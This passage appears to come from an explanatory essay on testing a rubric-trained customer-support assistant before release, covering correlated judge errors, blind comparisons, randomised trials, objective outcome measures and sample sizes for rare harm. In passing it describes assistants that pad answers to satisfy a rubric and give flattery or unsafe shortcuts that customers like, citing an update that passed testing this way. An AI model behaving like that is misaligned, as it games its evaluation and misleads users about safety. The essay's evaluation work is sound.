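The benefit of a majority vote among rubric judges depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three judges each wrongly pass 10% of unmet criteria independently, a majority vote wrongly passes 2.8%. If they all make mistakes on the same answers, the vote still wrongly passes 10% and requires three times as many judge calls. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions in a weak and a strong judge, which suggests that the second case may be closer to the truth.

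### Deciding whether to release

All the checks during training rely in some way on the rubric or on another set of written criteria. Before release, the company needs judges who have never seen the rubric to compare the new assistant's answers with the current one's, in both orders. The company should write the judges' instructions before looking at the results. In the Scale AI study, the trained model would have failed a test like this in all four main runs. It came closest to passing in the science run with the strong judge, where it won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

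Such a test can reveal padding, irrelevance and other faults that the rubric omits. It misses false claims that the judges also believe, and it can't show whether a customer managed to follow the advice.

The next step is a randomised trial in which half the customers get the new assistant and half get the current one. Their conversations should not have been used to learn or test the criteria, because the criteria may fit the habits of the people they came from. The trial can detect answers that language models rate highly but that annoy customers. It won't detect flattery or unsafe shortcuts that customers like, which is how the GPT-4o update passed testing.

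The company therefore has to choose in advance which outcomes to measure, and these shouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation. It could record whether the connection still works a week later, whether the customer phones the helpline, and whether the router's encryption is still on. If the share of routers with encryption on falls, the company should treat that as a reason not to release the new assistant, even if ratings go up. Some harm takes months to appear, so it also makes sense to keep a small random group of customers on the old assistant for longer.

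Rare harm will still not show up in averages, so an expert can look for it by reading a random sample of conversations from the trial. If the expert finds no serious case in n conversations, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 conversations, provided the expert recognises every case. If the harm falls mainly on one kind of customer, such as people with old printers, the company needs a sample that large from that group alone.
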